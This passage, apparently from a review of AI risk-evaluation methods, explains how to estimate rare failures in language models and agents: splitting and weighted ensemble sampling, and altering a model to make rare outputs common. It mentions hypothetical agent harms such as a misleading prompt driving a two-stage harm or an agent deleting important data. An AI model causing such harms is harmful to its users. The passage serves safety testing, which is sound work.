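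Multiplying the stages' success rates can give the wrong risk estimate when tests start from artificial states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a case in which one hidden cause determines whether every stage succeeds. Suppose a misleading prompt appears in 10% of runs and makes the agent pass both stages of a two-stage harm, while without the prompt it passes neither. If the tester sets up each stage from scratch, each has a 10% success rate and the product is 1%, although the true risk is 10%. Copying real runs that passed the first stage avoids the error, because the copies keep the misleading prompt.

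### Splitting with language models

Højmark and colleagues proposed adapting a related method, weighted ensemble sampling, to agents. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since applied it to single responses in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method keeps a fixed number of partly written responses, each with a weight. At intervals it sorts them into groups, copies responses in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. It then adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The resulting estimate is correct on average for any choice of groups.

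In one experiment, the estimated chance that a small model would turn an innocent opening into a toxic story was about 1.2 in 100,000. The best grouping used the model's internal activity early in the response and a toxicity score later, and was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was less efficient than ordinary sampling, because the start of a story reveals little about how toxic it will become. With random groups, 91% of the estimates were zero.

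An agent would be harder to split in this way, since copying it also means copying its files and any other systems it has changed. A useful measure of progress toward failure may also be hard to find. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a failure such as deleting important data is naturally a yes-or-no event. The ideal measure would be the chance that the run eventually fails, but at step 1 that is the number the developer wants to estimate. If the agent does the damage in a single unexpected call, there may be no intermediate state to branch from.

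Yang and colleagues instead alter the model to make the rare event common, then correct for the change by weighting each output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. They tested this on two small models, GPT-2 and a version of Gemma 2, with events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But the correction multiplies a ratio for every token, so small differences between the two models can compound over a long run and make the weights vary widely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which also samples from an altered distribution, covers only single questions to models that don't reason before answering, and leaves longer interactions to future work.
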